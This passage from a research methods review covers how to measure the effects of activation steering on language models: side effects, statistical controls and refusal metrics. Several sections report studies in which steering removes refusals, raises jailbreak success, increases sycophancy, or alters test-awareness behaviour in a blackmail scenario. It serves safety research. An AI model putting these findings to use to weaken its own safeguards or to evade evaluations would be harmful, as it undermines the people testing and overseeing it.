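Equal weighting treats compliance with harmful requests as being as important as one of the two bias scores, which is not an obvious choice. Yang and colleagues therefore recalculated *D* with a million random sets of weights. When every set of weights was equally likely, no other method dominated prompting in at least 99.8% of the draws on either model. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, that share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. The result is therefore solid for someone who cares about many of the metrics, but someone who cares about only one or two should look at those directly.

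Random weights don't stop gains and losses from cancelling out. Suppose a vector makes a model comply with everything, so its compliance with harmful requests rises by 30 percentage points and its refusals of harmless ones fall by 30 points. The first change adds to *D* and the second subtracts the same amount, so the model would appear undamaged. The paper's appendix reports the separate metrics, which are worth checking before relying on the composite.

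Another limitation is that the two Gemma 2 models date from 2024 and the larger has only 9 billion parameters. In AxBench, prompting improved a lot between the smaller and the larger model, while the mean difference didn't improve at all. Prompting may therefore compare even better in today's models, but two small models aren't enough to show that. Yang and colleagues also applied all the single-layer methods at layer 20. In AxBench, the mean difference scored higher at layer 10 of the smaller model than at layer 20 (0.30 against 0.18), so the curves for that model may understate how well some methods work.

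#### Damage in other languages

A trade-off measured on one kind of prompt may not hold for another. Yang and colleagues built their vectors in English and then gave the smaller model instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With the mean-difference method, the gain in the concept rating stayed at 0.31, but the loss in relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss in fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. The loss in relevance was larger in the new languages for 11 of the 13 methods compared. The concept rating alone would not have shown these losses.

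### Changes in other safety behaviours

Even 11 side effects can miss the one that matters. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked specifically for changes in other safety-related behaviours, such as flattery or political leaning. They used 17 datasets to test five steering methods on three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered towards one goal at a time, such as less hallucination, and measured what happened on the datasets for the other goals. They call the unintended change entanglement:

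$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{after}} - y_d^{\text{before}}\right)^2}$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset *d*.

*E* squares each change, so gains and losses can't cancel. The vector that makes a model comply with everything changes two scores by 30 points in opposite directions. For those two scores, *E* is 0.30, but their contribution to SteerScope's *D* is zero. The drawback is that *E* also counts improvements as side effects. Counting changes in either direction makes sense for something like political views, where neither direction is an improvement. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma's answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

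The largest side effects were in social behaviours, such as flattering the user and prolonging the conversation unnecessarily. These got worse by as much as 76%. For example, steering a model to answer harmful requests consistently made it more sycophantic. Side effects on reasoning tests stayed below 2% in all cases, so checking only reasoning accuracy would have made steering look nearly harmless.

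Siu and colleagues also divide the effect on the target by *E* to summarise the trade-off. Some of the highest ratios come from steering against bias, where even the successful interventions had an effect below 20%. As with the image edits, a ratio can be high because the intervention hardly changed anything, so it needs to be paired with a minimum effect on the target.

### What task accuracy can and cannot show

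Task accuracy is still the most common check for damage. It needs no judge, and a large drop is hard to dismiss. Anthropic's 2024 study of feature steering found that strong steering reduced capability and that steering one concept could change others. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) also describes a trade-off between controlling a model's behaviour and preserving its abilities.

Stable accuracy is much weaker evidence that the model is undamaged. In SteerScope, the MMLU score depends only on the logits of the answer options at a single step. A steered model could pick the right letter every time and still start repeating itself 50 words into a written reply. The maths and instruction-following tests are closer to normal use because the model writes up to 1,024 tokens.

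A test also can't detect much damage if the model already scores close to chance. On questions with four options, a model that starts at 27% can fall only two points before it does no better than guessing. Yang and colleagues suspect that such floor effects hid some of the damage in their smaller model. They may also have hidden damage on GPQA, one of the two reasoning tests in *SteeringSafety*. Its expert-level science questions are probably too hard for models of that size, and it was the only dataset on which scores hardly changed when the researchers steered models to answer harmful requests.

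Averages can also understate the damage. Ding and colleagues plot accuracy averaged over four tests and over the vectors for eight behaviours. If one vector lowered accuracy by 16 points and the other seven had no effect, the average would fall by just 2 points.

An increase in accuracy is also a side effect. Yang and colleagues found that some vectors slightly improved MMLU accuracy at low strength. When they reversed the vectors, the gains disappeared or turned into losses. The vectors therefore seem to affect the tested ability, and a different mix of questions might show a loss.

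A fall in accuracy isn't always damage. If a vector makes a model answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, the model will lose some lucky correct answers, as the researcher intended. The researcher should count wrong answers and "I don't know" answers separately, and decide before the experiment which count as harm. A study that makes a model refuse more also needs to test harmless requests, because MMLU questions won't show whether the model now refuses ordinary users.

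## Tuning, controls and statistical noise

Every point on a curve of effect against damage is an estimate from a limited number of prompts, so the best score from a search over many layers and strengths will usually be too high, even with a perfect judge.

### How picking the best setting inflates the score

Suppose a steering vector raises the share of formal emails by exactly 10 percentage points at every layer and strength. A researcher tries eight strengths at each of five layers, and each of the 40 results has a standard error of 5 points. The best result will show an increase of about 21 points on average, by chance, but the same setting will average 10 on new prompts.

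More generally, if the true effect is $\tau$ and each result has standard error $\sigma$, the average best score among *N* settings is

$$\text{best} = \tau + c_N\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $c_N$ is the average of the largest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two settings. The errors usually do correlate, because all settings share the same prompts and the same unsteered replies.

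| Settings tried | Best score, independent errors | Best score, correlation 0.5 | Same setting on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 14.1 | 10 |
| 10 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 10 |
| 40 | 20.8 | 17.6 | 10 |
| 100 | 22.5 | 18.9 | 10 |

If errors are independent, searching over 40 settings would make a vector with no effect seem to gain about 11 points. A method tuned over 40 settings would also score about 5 points higher than an equally good one tuned over five, so each method should get a similar number of tries. That includes prompting, where the tries are different wordings.

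### Fixing the choices beforehand

A reasonable procedure is:

1. Divide the prompts into three sets, for building the vector, choosing the operating point and running the final test.
2. Write down the metric for choosing the operating point, every metric for the claim, and the smallest effect that would count as a success.
3. Try all the layers and strengths on the second set and choose one operating point.
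4. Run the final test once, at that point.
5. Report the test result together with the whole sweep.

The sets used for building, tuning and testing a vector shouldn't share near-duplicate items. Gao and colleagues put all social situations with the same setting and behaviour into the same set. They also fixed the strength and the layer, about three quarters of the way through the model, before they tested any new answer format. A study that doesn't tune anything needs only two sets. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for instance, used half of its 100 items to build its vector and the other half to test it.

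Testing on new prompts removes the score inflation that comes from luck, but not the part caused by consistent errors in the judge's scores. If the judge scores polite emails as formal, a search over 40 settings will tend to pick the one that makes the emails most polite, and that setting will score just as well on new prompts. This is the reason to choose the operating point with one metric and test the claim with another.

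In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to change how many events in a model's stories altered the relationships between characters. They picked the layer where a probe best predicted whether the next event would be of this kind, then measured the effect of steering by counting such events in new stories.

Their choice of model is a weaker point, as they acknowledge. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, steering worked in both directions on an OLMo model but not on a Gemma model, so they used OLMo for the main experiment. Its 100 stories per condition reused the pilot's 30 random seeds. If luck had inflated the pilot's effect by 10 points, the main result would still be about 3 points too high. Reporting the 70 new seeds separately would avoid this.

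Dropping models can have a similar effect. Gao and colleagues reported one method only for the three of four models on which it had improved the validation score. They set this rule in advance, so it wasn't cherry-picking, but the results apply only to models on which the method works.

Results at every strength tested are worth reporting because a single strength can be unrepresentative. Bas and Novak found that the target trait grew stronger at low strengths, peaked, and then faded as the text became incoherent. Vectors from small datasets peaked at lower strengths, at least for their vegan persona. Comparing two vectors at one fixed strength could therefore test one at its peak and the other well past it.

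#### Several metrics, several chances

Testing more metrics also makes a false positive more likely. If steering affects none of five independent metrics, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes the usual 5% significance test. Holm's correction accounts for this by sorting the metrics by p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. With five metrics, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on until one fails. With p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, only the first two metrics pass.

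A correction for multiple comparisons works only if it covers everything the researcher tested. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, therefore applies the correction to every comparison it runs, including any the researcher doesn't plan to report.

### What each control rules out

A gain on new prompts shows that the intervention changed the score, but not that the concept the vector is named after caused the change.

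| Control | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Unsteered model, run in the same software | The score was already high, or the software changed the replies |
| Many random vectors of equal length | Any push of that size has this effect |
| Vectors from shuffled labels | The construction method produces the effect without the concept |
| The reversed vector | Both directions disturb the model in the same way |
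| A prompt asking for the behaviour | Steering was unnecessary, or the metric can't detect the behaviour |
| A vector for a related concept | The effect comes from something broader than the named concept |

The unsteered control should use the same code as the steered runs. *From Behavior to Mechanism* runs its steering code at zero strength, which would reveal any difference between that setup and the software that produced the original replies.

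The prompt shows how much of the effect a user could get without changing the activations. It also checks the metric. If neither the steering vector nor a direct request for formal emails raises the formality score, the researcher should suspect the score before concluding that the vector doesn't work.

#### Random vectors

Random vectors sometimes have a considerable effect. In a reader's quick test of the vector from *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a single random vector of the same size shifted several behaviours. But *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that a random direction moved the judge's score by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the normal strength.

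Both results come from one random vector or one random seed, so neither shows how much random vectors vary. A researcher with *B* random vectors, of which *b* have at least as large an effect as the real one, can calculate

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

With one random vector, the *p*-value can't fall below 0.5, however well the real vector does. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random vectors, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99.

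Researchers can use fewer random vectors if they assume that the vectors' effects follow a bell curve. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used eight random vectors per model and divided every effect by the standard deviation of the random vectors' effects. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 of these standard deviations from the random average. This matches the usual 1% cut-off when the standard deviation comes from only eight values. With a very large number of random vectors, the cut-off would be about 2.6.

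Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people typically shifted the model's choices in two gambling tasks by less than one standard deviation, and none of the 40 combinations of method, model and task passed the comparison with random vectors. Some might have looked like small successes if they had been compared with zero instead.

#### Vectors from real text

Random vectors are still a fairly easy control to beat. A model's activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions barely touches them. *SteerCheck* (2026) therefore adds two harder controls. One uses random directions restricted to the eight along which the activations vary most. The other keeps the original contrast pairs but flips each pair's sign at random:

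$$v_{\text{shuffled}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the two activations in pair *i*, and $\varepsilon_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

*SteerCheck* warns that the shuffled vector can still point partly along the real one. Suppose each difference consists of a shared part of length *m*, which represents the concept, and an individual part of length *s*. The random signs shrink both parts by about the same factor, $1/\sqrt{n}$. Once the researcher scales the vector back up to full length, its typical cosine similarity to the concept, ignoring sign, is therefore about

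$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+s^2}}$$

If the two parts are equally long, this is 0.71, and collecting more pairs doesn't lower it. About half of the shuffled vectors will push towards the concept and half away from it, so a researcher should look at many of them before concluding from one strong shuffled vector that the real vector is meaningless.

Control vectors built from contrasts in unrelated text can be an even harder test. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested vectors meant to make a model less aware that it is being tested. The team built a control vector from two sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf. In a test scenario about blackmail, this vector changed GLM-5's behaviour about as much as a vector for test awareness did. Adding and subtracting the book vector had opposite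 effects, so a reversed-vector control would not have exposed the problem.

The team was replicating a method from Anthropic. *igor ivanov s shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card in which random controls had much smaller effects than one of the test-awareness vectors. The two results are compatible, because they come from different models and the book vector comes from real sentences. But the GLM-5 result suggests that the real vector's effect should stand out from the effects of a set of vectors for unrelated contrasts, as well as from those of random vectors.

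#### Reversed and related vectors

Testing the reversed vector helps distinguish steering from general damage. If adding and subtracting a formality vector both reduce the number of contractions, the model may just be writing broken sentences.

Kocielnik and colleagues measure the "swing", which is the score with the vector added minus the score with it subtracted. This cancels damage that is the same in both directions, but it can hide which direction worked. A vector that raises the score by 20 points when added and lowers it by 20 when subtracted has a swing of 40. A vector that lowers the score by 10 when added and by 50 when subtracted also has a swing of 40, even though adding it makes the model worse at the target behaviour. The two effects should appear separately in the results.

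Steering with a related concept is often the most informative control. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20b with scheming-related features and measured how aware the model seemed of being evaluated. Sycophancy-related features raised this awareness by a similar amount, so the increase isn't evidence of a special link between scheming and evaluation awareness.

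Kocielnik and colleagues instead removed possible shortcuts from the vector itself. Some of their vectors came from instructions to take risks in a particular task, such as turning over as many cards as possible, and might simply make the model prefer large numbers. After the researchers removed 12 directions for such surface cues, these vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, while vectors built from the model's own choices kept 74%.

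### More replies or more prompts

A score varies because prompts differ and because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources. For *n* prompts with *K* replies each,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

where *x* is a prompt's long-run average score and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of single replies to prompt *i*.

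Sampling more replies per prompt shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, the prompts' long-run success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two replies per prompt reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of replies can reduce it by more than two thirds. Beyond about five replies per prompt, it's usually better to add prompts.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next token, removes the variation between replies to the same prompt. *From Behavior to Mechanism* does this so that any difference between outputs must come from the steering strength. Miller advises against it unless the claim is about the model at that temperature, because it can change the average score and increase the differences between prompts. For example, a prompt that had a 60% chance of producing a formal email would always produce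 one.

### A paired example with an interval

Suppose the final test of the formality vector has 100 prompts, with five steered and five unsteered replies to each. For every prompt, the researcher calculates the share of formal replies in each condition. The shares average 40% without steering and 50% with it, and their standard deviation across prompts is 40 percentage points in both conditions. The steered and unsteered shares have a correlation of 0.5, because some prompts tend to produce formal replies with or without steering.

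The paired method takes the difference $d_i$ for each prompt and calculates the standard error from those differences:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Here the differences have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{40^2 + 40^2 - 2 \times 0.5 \times 40 \times 40} = 40$$

so the standard error is $40/\sqrt{100} = 4$, and the 95% interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 4. The table compares this with two common shortcuts:

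| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all 500 replies per condition as independent | 3.1 | 3.9 to 16.1 |
| Average by prompt, but ignore the pairing | 5.7 | −1.1 to 21.1 |
| Average by prompt and take differences | 4.0 | 2.2 to 17.8 |

Treating the replies as independent makes the interval too narrow, because five replies to one prompt give less information than one reply to each of five prompts. Ignoring the pairing makes the interval too wide, which would hide the effect here. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to more than two conditions, such as a sweep of several strengths on the same prompts.

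The prompts may also be related. Suppose the 100 prompts are 20 situations in five wordings each, and the differences within a situation have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error then grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 4 \times 0.5} \approx 1.73$, to 6.9, and the interval becomes −3.6 to 23.6, which includes zero, so the vector may have no effect.

Researchers can allow for this by adding up the differences within each group *c* before squaring them:

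$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

Researchers can also resample whole groups many times and measure how much the average varies, as *evalci* does. In one reading test, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 analysis by Messing, which found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small, so the correct intervals would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

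All of these intervals treat the vector as fixed. They indicate how this vector would perform on similar prompts, but not how the method would perform with a new set of contrast pairs. To make a claim about the method, the researcher has to build several vectors and include the variation between them in the interval. Kocielnik and colleagues varied how they built their vectors and clustered their standard errors by vector.

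It helps to work out the required number of prompts in advance. With the example's standard deviation of 40 points and independent prompts, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain requires about 125 prompts, and the same chance of detecting a 5-point gain requires about 500.

Small tests are particularly misleading for side effects because they often fail to detect real damage. If accuracy changes by −1 ± 4 points, the vector may have reduced accuracy by as much as 5 points. To claim that the vector did no meaningful damage, the researcher should set a tolerable loss before the test, such as 2 points, and check that the interval excludes any larger loss.

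### How many prompts moved the wrong way

Steering can improve the average result while shifting behaviour the wrong way on some prompts, as Tan and colleagues found in multiple-choice tests. Researchers should therefore report the share of such prompts alongside the average.

The share of pairs whose score moved in a given direction is easy to calculate from answer probabilities because they have no sampling noise. Gao and colleagues report that the score moved towards the letter used to build the vector in 94–98% of pairs, depending on how they reassigned the letters, so the average didn't come from a few extreme cases.

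In free text, noise alone makes many prompts seem to move the wrong way. Suppose every reply has an even chance of being formal and steering towards formality does nothing. With five replies per condition, about 38% of prompts will still show fewer formal replies under steering. A researcher can measure this noise by generating a second set of unsteered replies and comparing it with the first. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a null test, in which the true effect is zero. If 38% of prompts fall in the null test and 35% fall under steering, there is little evidence that the vector backfires on particular prompts. The researcher can check by collecting more replies for the prompts that fell and seeing whether they fall again.

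## Refusal: how conclusions moved with the metric

A steering study with good controls and narrow intervals can still mislead if its score lumps different outcomes together, as "refusal rate" often does. Suppose a user asks how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, a harmless request that a cautious model might turn down. The model could respond in at least four ways:

| Outcome | Example reply | Refusal phrase? | Did the user get help? |
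|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with weapons." | Yes | No |
| Deflecting | "Knives can be dangerous. Why not mime the scene?" | No | No |
| Complying uselessly | "Sure, here is a guide to making a prop knife." (The reply ends there.) | No | No |
| Complying usefully | "Cut the blade from craft foam and paint it silver." | No | Yes |

If a model refused, deflected, complied uselessly and helped equally often, a program that searches for refusal phrases would report 25% refusals, although 75% of users got no help. For harmful requests, the same program would make deflection and useless compliance look like safety failures, although neither gave the user any harmful help.

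### Log-odds of refusal tokens

The fastest metric uses only the model's probabilities for the first token of the reply, so the model doesn't have to generate one. Models tend to begin refusals with one of a small set of tokens, and a researcher can add up the probabilities of those tokens. *What Drives Representation Steering?* takes the log-odds of this total, as Wang and colleagues did for a single forbidden answer. A total of 50% gives a score of 0, 95% gives about 2.9, and 5% gives about −2.9. The score is continuous and takes one forward pass per prompt, so it works well for comparing candidate vectors from many layers and positions.

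*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) compares refusal tokens with a list of compliance tokens instead of with all other tokens. If steering leads the model to open with something else, such as a question, the comparison with all other tokens counts that as less refusal, but the comparison with compliance tokens may not change.

Both versions depend on the list of tokens. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, chose the tokens that appeared most often in each model's refusals. Their list for Llama 3.1 includes "cannot" and "provide", but also "i", "can" and "that". They consider the overlap with ordinary replies negligible because they look only at the first four tokens, where compliant replies rarely use these words.

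That is plausible for an unsteered model, but a friendliness vector could make replies begin with "I'd love to help", which would raise the refusal score even as the model became more willing to comply. Li and Kasneci use these tokens only to train their method. They test it with judges that score whole replies, which avoids most of the problem.

### Matching refusal phrases

Phrase matching checks the finished reply, but only for fixed strings. The list in *What Drives Representation Steering?* has 12 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot". Glass and colleagues use a broader list of 22, which also includes "illegal" and "harmful", and count a match anywhere in the reply.

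Glass and colleagues compared their list with a language model judge on replies to harmful requests. *Genesis Steering* (October 2026) made a similar comparison on harmless requests, using a narrower set of explicit refusal phrases. The errors went in opposite directions:

| | Harmless requests (*Genesis Steering*) | Harmful requests (Glass and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Replies compared | 28,400 | 3,000 |
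| Refusals according to the judge | 46.3% | 58.6% |
| Refusals according to phrases | 34.4% | 63.1% |
| Agreement | 85.2% | 92.4% |
| Only the judge found a refusal | about 13% | about 1.5% |
| Only the phrases indicated a refusal | about 1.5% | about 6% |

(The last two rows follow from the three above them.)

On harmless requests, phrase matching missed about 29% of the replies that the judge labelled as refusals. The judge's instructions count deflecting and moralising as refusal, and both often occur without a stock phrase. The comparison shows that the two scores measure different things, but not that 46.3% is the true refusal rate, because nobody labelled these replies by hand. The 46.3% figure also combines many vectors and strengths, including strong steering towards refusal, so it isn't the rate at which these models normally refuse harmless requests.

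On harmful requests, most of the disagreements came from replies that gave a warning and then complied. Glass and colleagues reviewed about a fifth of the disagreements, or roughly 45 replies, and found that the judge was right every time.

Phrase matching can therefore overstate or understate the refusal rate. Suppose steering changes "I can't help with that" to "This may be illegal, but here is how". A list broad enough to include "illegal" counts both replies as refusals, even though the second complies. If steering instead changes the refusal to a lecture with none of the usual phrases, a short list counts the lecture as compliance, and steering appears to have completely succeeded.

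### Why Arditi and colleagues used two scores

Much of this research builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi and colleagues. They showed that removing one direction from a chat model's activations could stop it from refusing harmful requests, and that adding the direction could make it refuse harmless ones. They reported a refusal score based on phrase matching and a safety score from Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that classifies content as safe or unsafe.

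The two scores measure different things, because a reply can lack a refusal phrase without containing anything harmful. *What Drives Representation Steering?* gives this as its reason for using Llama Guard 2 on harmful requests. For example, the gibberish about the door lock would count as a non-refusal on the first score and probably as safe on the second.

The scores are most informative together, reply by reply:

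| | Llama Guard 2: safe | Llama Guard 2: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase | The model probably declined | The model may have given a warning and then complied |
| No refusal phrase | Deflection, useless compliance or broken text | The model probably complied |

The averages of the two scores can also show part of this. If 10% of replies to harmful requests contain a refusal phrase and 60% are unsafe, at least 30% are safe but contain no refusal phrase. Reporting only the refusal score would hide those replies.

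The safety score can't distinguish between outcomes on harmless requests such as the prop knife example, where all four outcomes are safe. *What Drives Representation Steering?* therefore uses phrase matching for harmless requests and the safety score for harmful ones, but calls both results "attack success rate". On harmless requests the term means the share of replies without a refusal phrase, and on harmful requests it means the share that Llama Guard 2 labels unsafe, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

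The same paper uses log-odds to choose the vector, as Arditi and colleagues did, with slight changes. Adding a candidate must make refusal more likely than not on harmless prompts, and removing its direction must barely change the model's other predictions on those prompts. The paper then evaluates the chosen vector with phrases and the classifier, so it doesn't test the vector with the same metric that selected it.

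### Harmful content and useful help

A safety classifier may label a reply unsafe even if the reply would help nobody. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts a reply as harmful only if it is unsafe, addresses the request and gives effective help. For each harmful request, it includes four harmful replies and eight others: a refusal, a warning, a redirection to something safer, three off-topic replies, a repetition of the request, and an empty promise such as "Sure, here is a guide".

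They then checked whether each metric gave all four harmful replies a higher score than the others. A perfect result in this table is 1:

| Metric | Against refusals | Against redirections | Against off-topic replies | Against empty promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common list of refusal phrases (GCG) | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| ShieldGemma, a safety classifier | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
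| JailbreakBench judge | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| StrongREJECT judge | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

(Ties count as 0 in the first two columns and as 0.5 in the last two.)

The phrase list almost never separated redirections from harmful replies. ShieldGemma separated them perfectly but performed very badly on off-topic replies and empty promises. The JailbreakBench judge, a standard choice in jailbreak research, gave empty promises an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1. It is already instructed to classify such replies as safe, so better instructions alone may not solve the problem. For one request, it gave an empty promise a score of 1 and a reply with real harmful content only 0.667.

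The test is strict because a metric has to detect all four harmful replies. A classifier that detected 80% of harmful replies, with independent misses, would detect all four for only 41% of requests, so a low score on this test doesn't mean a classifier usually misjudges individual replies. Some classifiers do have serious gaps, though. One version of Llama Guard gave harmful replies an average score of 0.082 when they were presented as educational examples of what not to do.

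StrongREJECT scored 0.750 overall, the highest of the prompted judges. Its rubric counts off-topic or unspecific replies as refusals and ignores disclaimers. Counting the words a reply shares with a reference harmful answer scored higher, at 0.823, probably because a reply that only promises to help shares few words with a full answer. That method needs a reference answer for every request, and repetitive steered text might score well just by including the right words.

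Replies that neither refuse nor help are a problem in steering studies. *Genesis Steering* gives its judge four labels: refusal, on-topic compliance, off-topic text and gibberish. On harmless requests, 6.2% of replies were off-topic or gibberish, so subtracting the refusal rate from 100% would overstate compliance by 6.2 percentage points.

The compliance label covers any reply that begins to fulfil the request. In one test on harmful requests, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model complied with 75% of them at a moderate steering strength, and 2% of its replies broke down into repetition. At a higher strength, the compliance rate rose to 90%, but half of all replies broke down, so at least 40% of replies must have counted as compliant despite breaking down. The paper excludes the 90% result because it rejects any strength at which more than 10% of replies break down.

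### How much is a partial refusal worth?

Replies that combine a refusal with an answer don't fit any of the four outcomes neatly. Li and Kasneci's rule, which came up earlier, counts a partial refusal as half a refusal. Suppose that out of 100 replies to harmless requests, 10 only decline, 20 apologise and then answer, and 70 simply answer. The refusal rate is:

- 10% if an answer after an apology counts as compliance, as in the instructions that Glass and colleagues give their judge
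- 20% if it counts as half
- 30% if any reply containing "sorry" counts as a refusal

Giving half weight to a response that apologizes or warns but still answers is defensible for harmless requests, since an unnecessary apology is annoying but does much less harm than no answer. It makes little sense for harmful requests, where an attacker can skip the warning and read the rest. Li and Kasneci use half weights only for harmless requests and score harmful ones with StrongREJECT.

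They also labelled 250 randomly chosen replies by hand, and GPT-4o gave the same label for 248. In both disagreements, GPT-4o chose partial refusal where the person chose full refusal. One of the two replies was to a request for a fictional character's birth certificate. These two errors change the refusal rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

The 99.2% agreement is only weak reassurance. False refusals were rare in most of their tests, so the sample may have contained only a handful, and when one label is that rare, raw agreement can be high even if that label is often wrong. A sample with more refusals would be a better test.

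The labels also merge some of the four outcomes. Full refusal includes replies that only suggest alternatives, and full compliance includes any direct attempt to answer, however inaccurate or irrelevant. The false refusal rate is therefore reasonable evidence about willingness to answer, but it does not measure the quality of the help.

### When a "safe" model is easier to jailbreak

Even a good score can give the wrong verdict if the test prompts are too easy. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tried to make models refuse fewer harmless requests without becoming less safe. They tested five steering methods on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and divided the evaluation into four questions:

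1. Does the model answer more harmless requests that merely sound dangerous?
2. Does it keep its fluency and its accuracy on general knowledge and maths?
3. Does it still give safe replies to harmful requests?
4. Does it still do so when a jailbreak prompt precedes the harmful request?

They used phrase matching for the first question and Llama Guard 2 for the last two. They also gave every method examples of harmful requests that the model should keep refusing. These are the results for the standard mean-difference vector, before and after steering:

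| Model | Harmless requests without a refusal phrase | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Across all five methods, safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 percentage points. Safety on ordinary harmful requests fell significantly in only four of the 20 (including this vector on the smaller Llama model), and general abilities mostly held up, so a researcher who stopped after the third question would have called most of these models safe. The paper's text gives the largest model's loss under jailbreaks as 35–55%, but this is relative to its starting score of 55%. The absolute loss was 19 to 30 points.

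Part of the explanation may be how Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength. They picked the one that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless and harmful requests on a validation set. They didn't use jailbreaks to make this choice, so the procedure protected the models only on ordinary harmful requests, which came from the same dataset as the test.

They suggest that the failures also occur because jailbreak prompts make the activations for a harmful request look more like those for a harmless one. A vector that encourages compliance with harmless requests would then also encourage compliance with disguised harmful ones. A plot of the activations' two main directions of variation supports this, but doesn't prove that the overlap causes the failures.

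The size of the loss is uncertain because Llama Guard 2 doesn't measure usefulness, and some of the unsafe replies may have been empty promises. But Li and Kasneci found a similar pattern with a StrongREJECT judge. They steered three models with vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, none of which directly targets refusal. The table shows how much the attack success rate rose, in percentage points, averaged over the three vectors:

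| Model | Harmful requests without a jailbreak | Jailbreak with the largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.6 | +24.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +1.4 | +36.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +8.0 | +26.5 |

Reversing the vectors made both Qwen models more resistant to most of the attacks, so steering does not always make a model easier to jailbreak.

Goyal and Daumé's first three tests support the claim that most of the steered models handled ordinary harmful requests about as safely as before. They don't support the broader claim that steering left the models' safety unchanged, which also requires a test with jailbreaks. Even with that test, the claim should name the attacks used, because others could still succeed.

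Testing only harmful requests leads to the opposite mistake. Li and Kasneci developed a way to remove the part of a vector that reduces safety, while limiting false refusals and changes to the intended effect. For the corrigibility vector on Llama, dropping both limits gave the lowest attack success rate, 0.7 points below the unsteered model's, compared with 1.6 points above it when the limits were kept. Attack success alone would have favoured the version without limits, even though its false refusal rate rose by 50 points and it became much less corrigible.

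### Which claims survive

The best-supported claim is that adding or subtracting one vector can strongly change how often a chat model refuses. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, adding the mean-difference vector reduced the share of harmless requests answered without a refusal phrase from at least 99% to at most 3% in three models. Subtracting it raised the share of harmful requests that got unsafe replies from at most 4% to at least 80%. Glass and colleagues edited the weights of five models to remove or weaken the refusal direction, and the average refusal rate, as scored by their judge, fell from 90% to 6%. Phrase matching and judges disagree far too little to explain such changes.

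The claim also holds when the vector described earlier is compared with a random one. At the moderate strength in *Genesis Steering*, the Tülu model complied with 75% of harmful requests when steered with the earlier vector and 4% with the random vector, compared with 3% when unsteered. But a vector built from the answer letters of multiple-choice refusal questions also reached only 4%.

A single direction can control refusal even if refusal also depends on other things. Li and Kasneci removed the standard refusal direction from their steering vectors, which restored little of the safety lost to steering. On two of the three models, the worst attack success rate hardly changed (63.5% to 61.4%, and 51.2% to 51.4%), which suggests that something else in the vectors also affects refusal.

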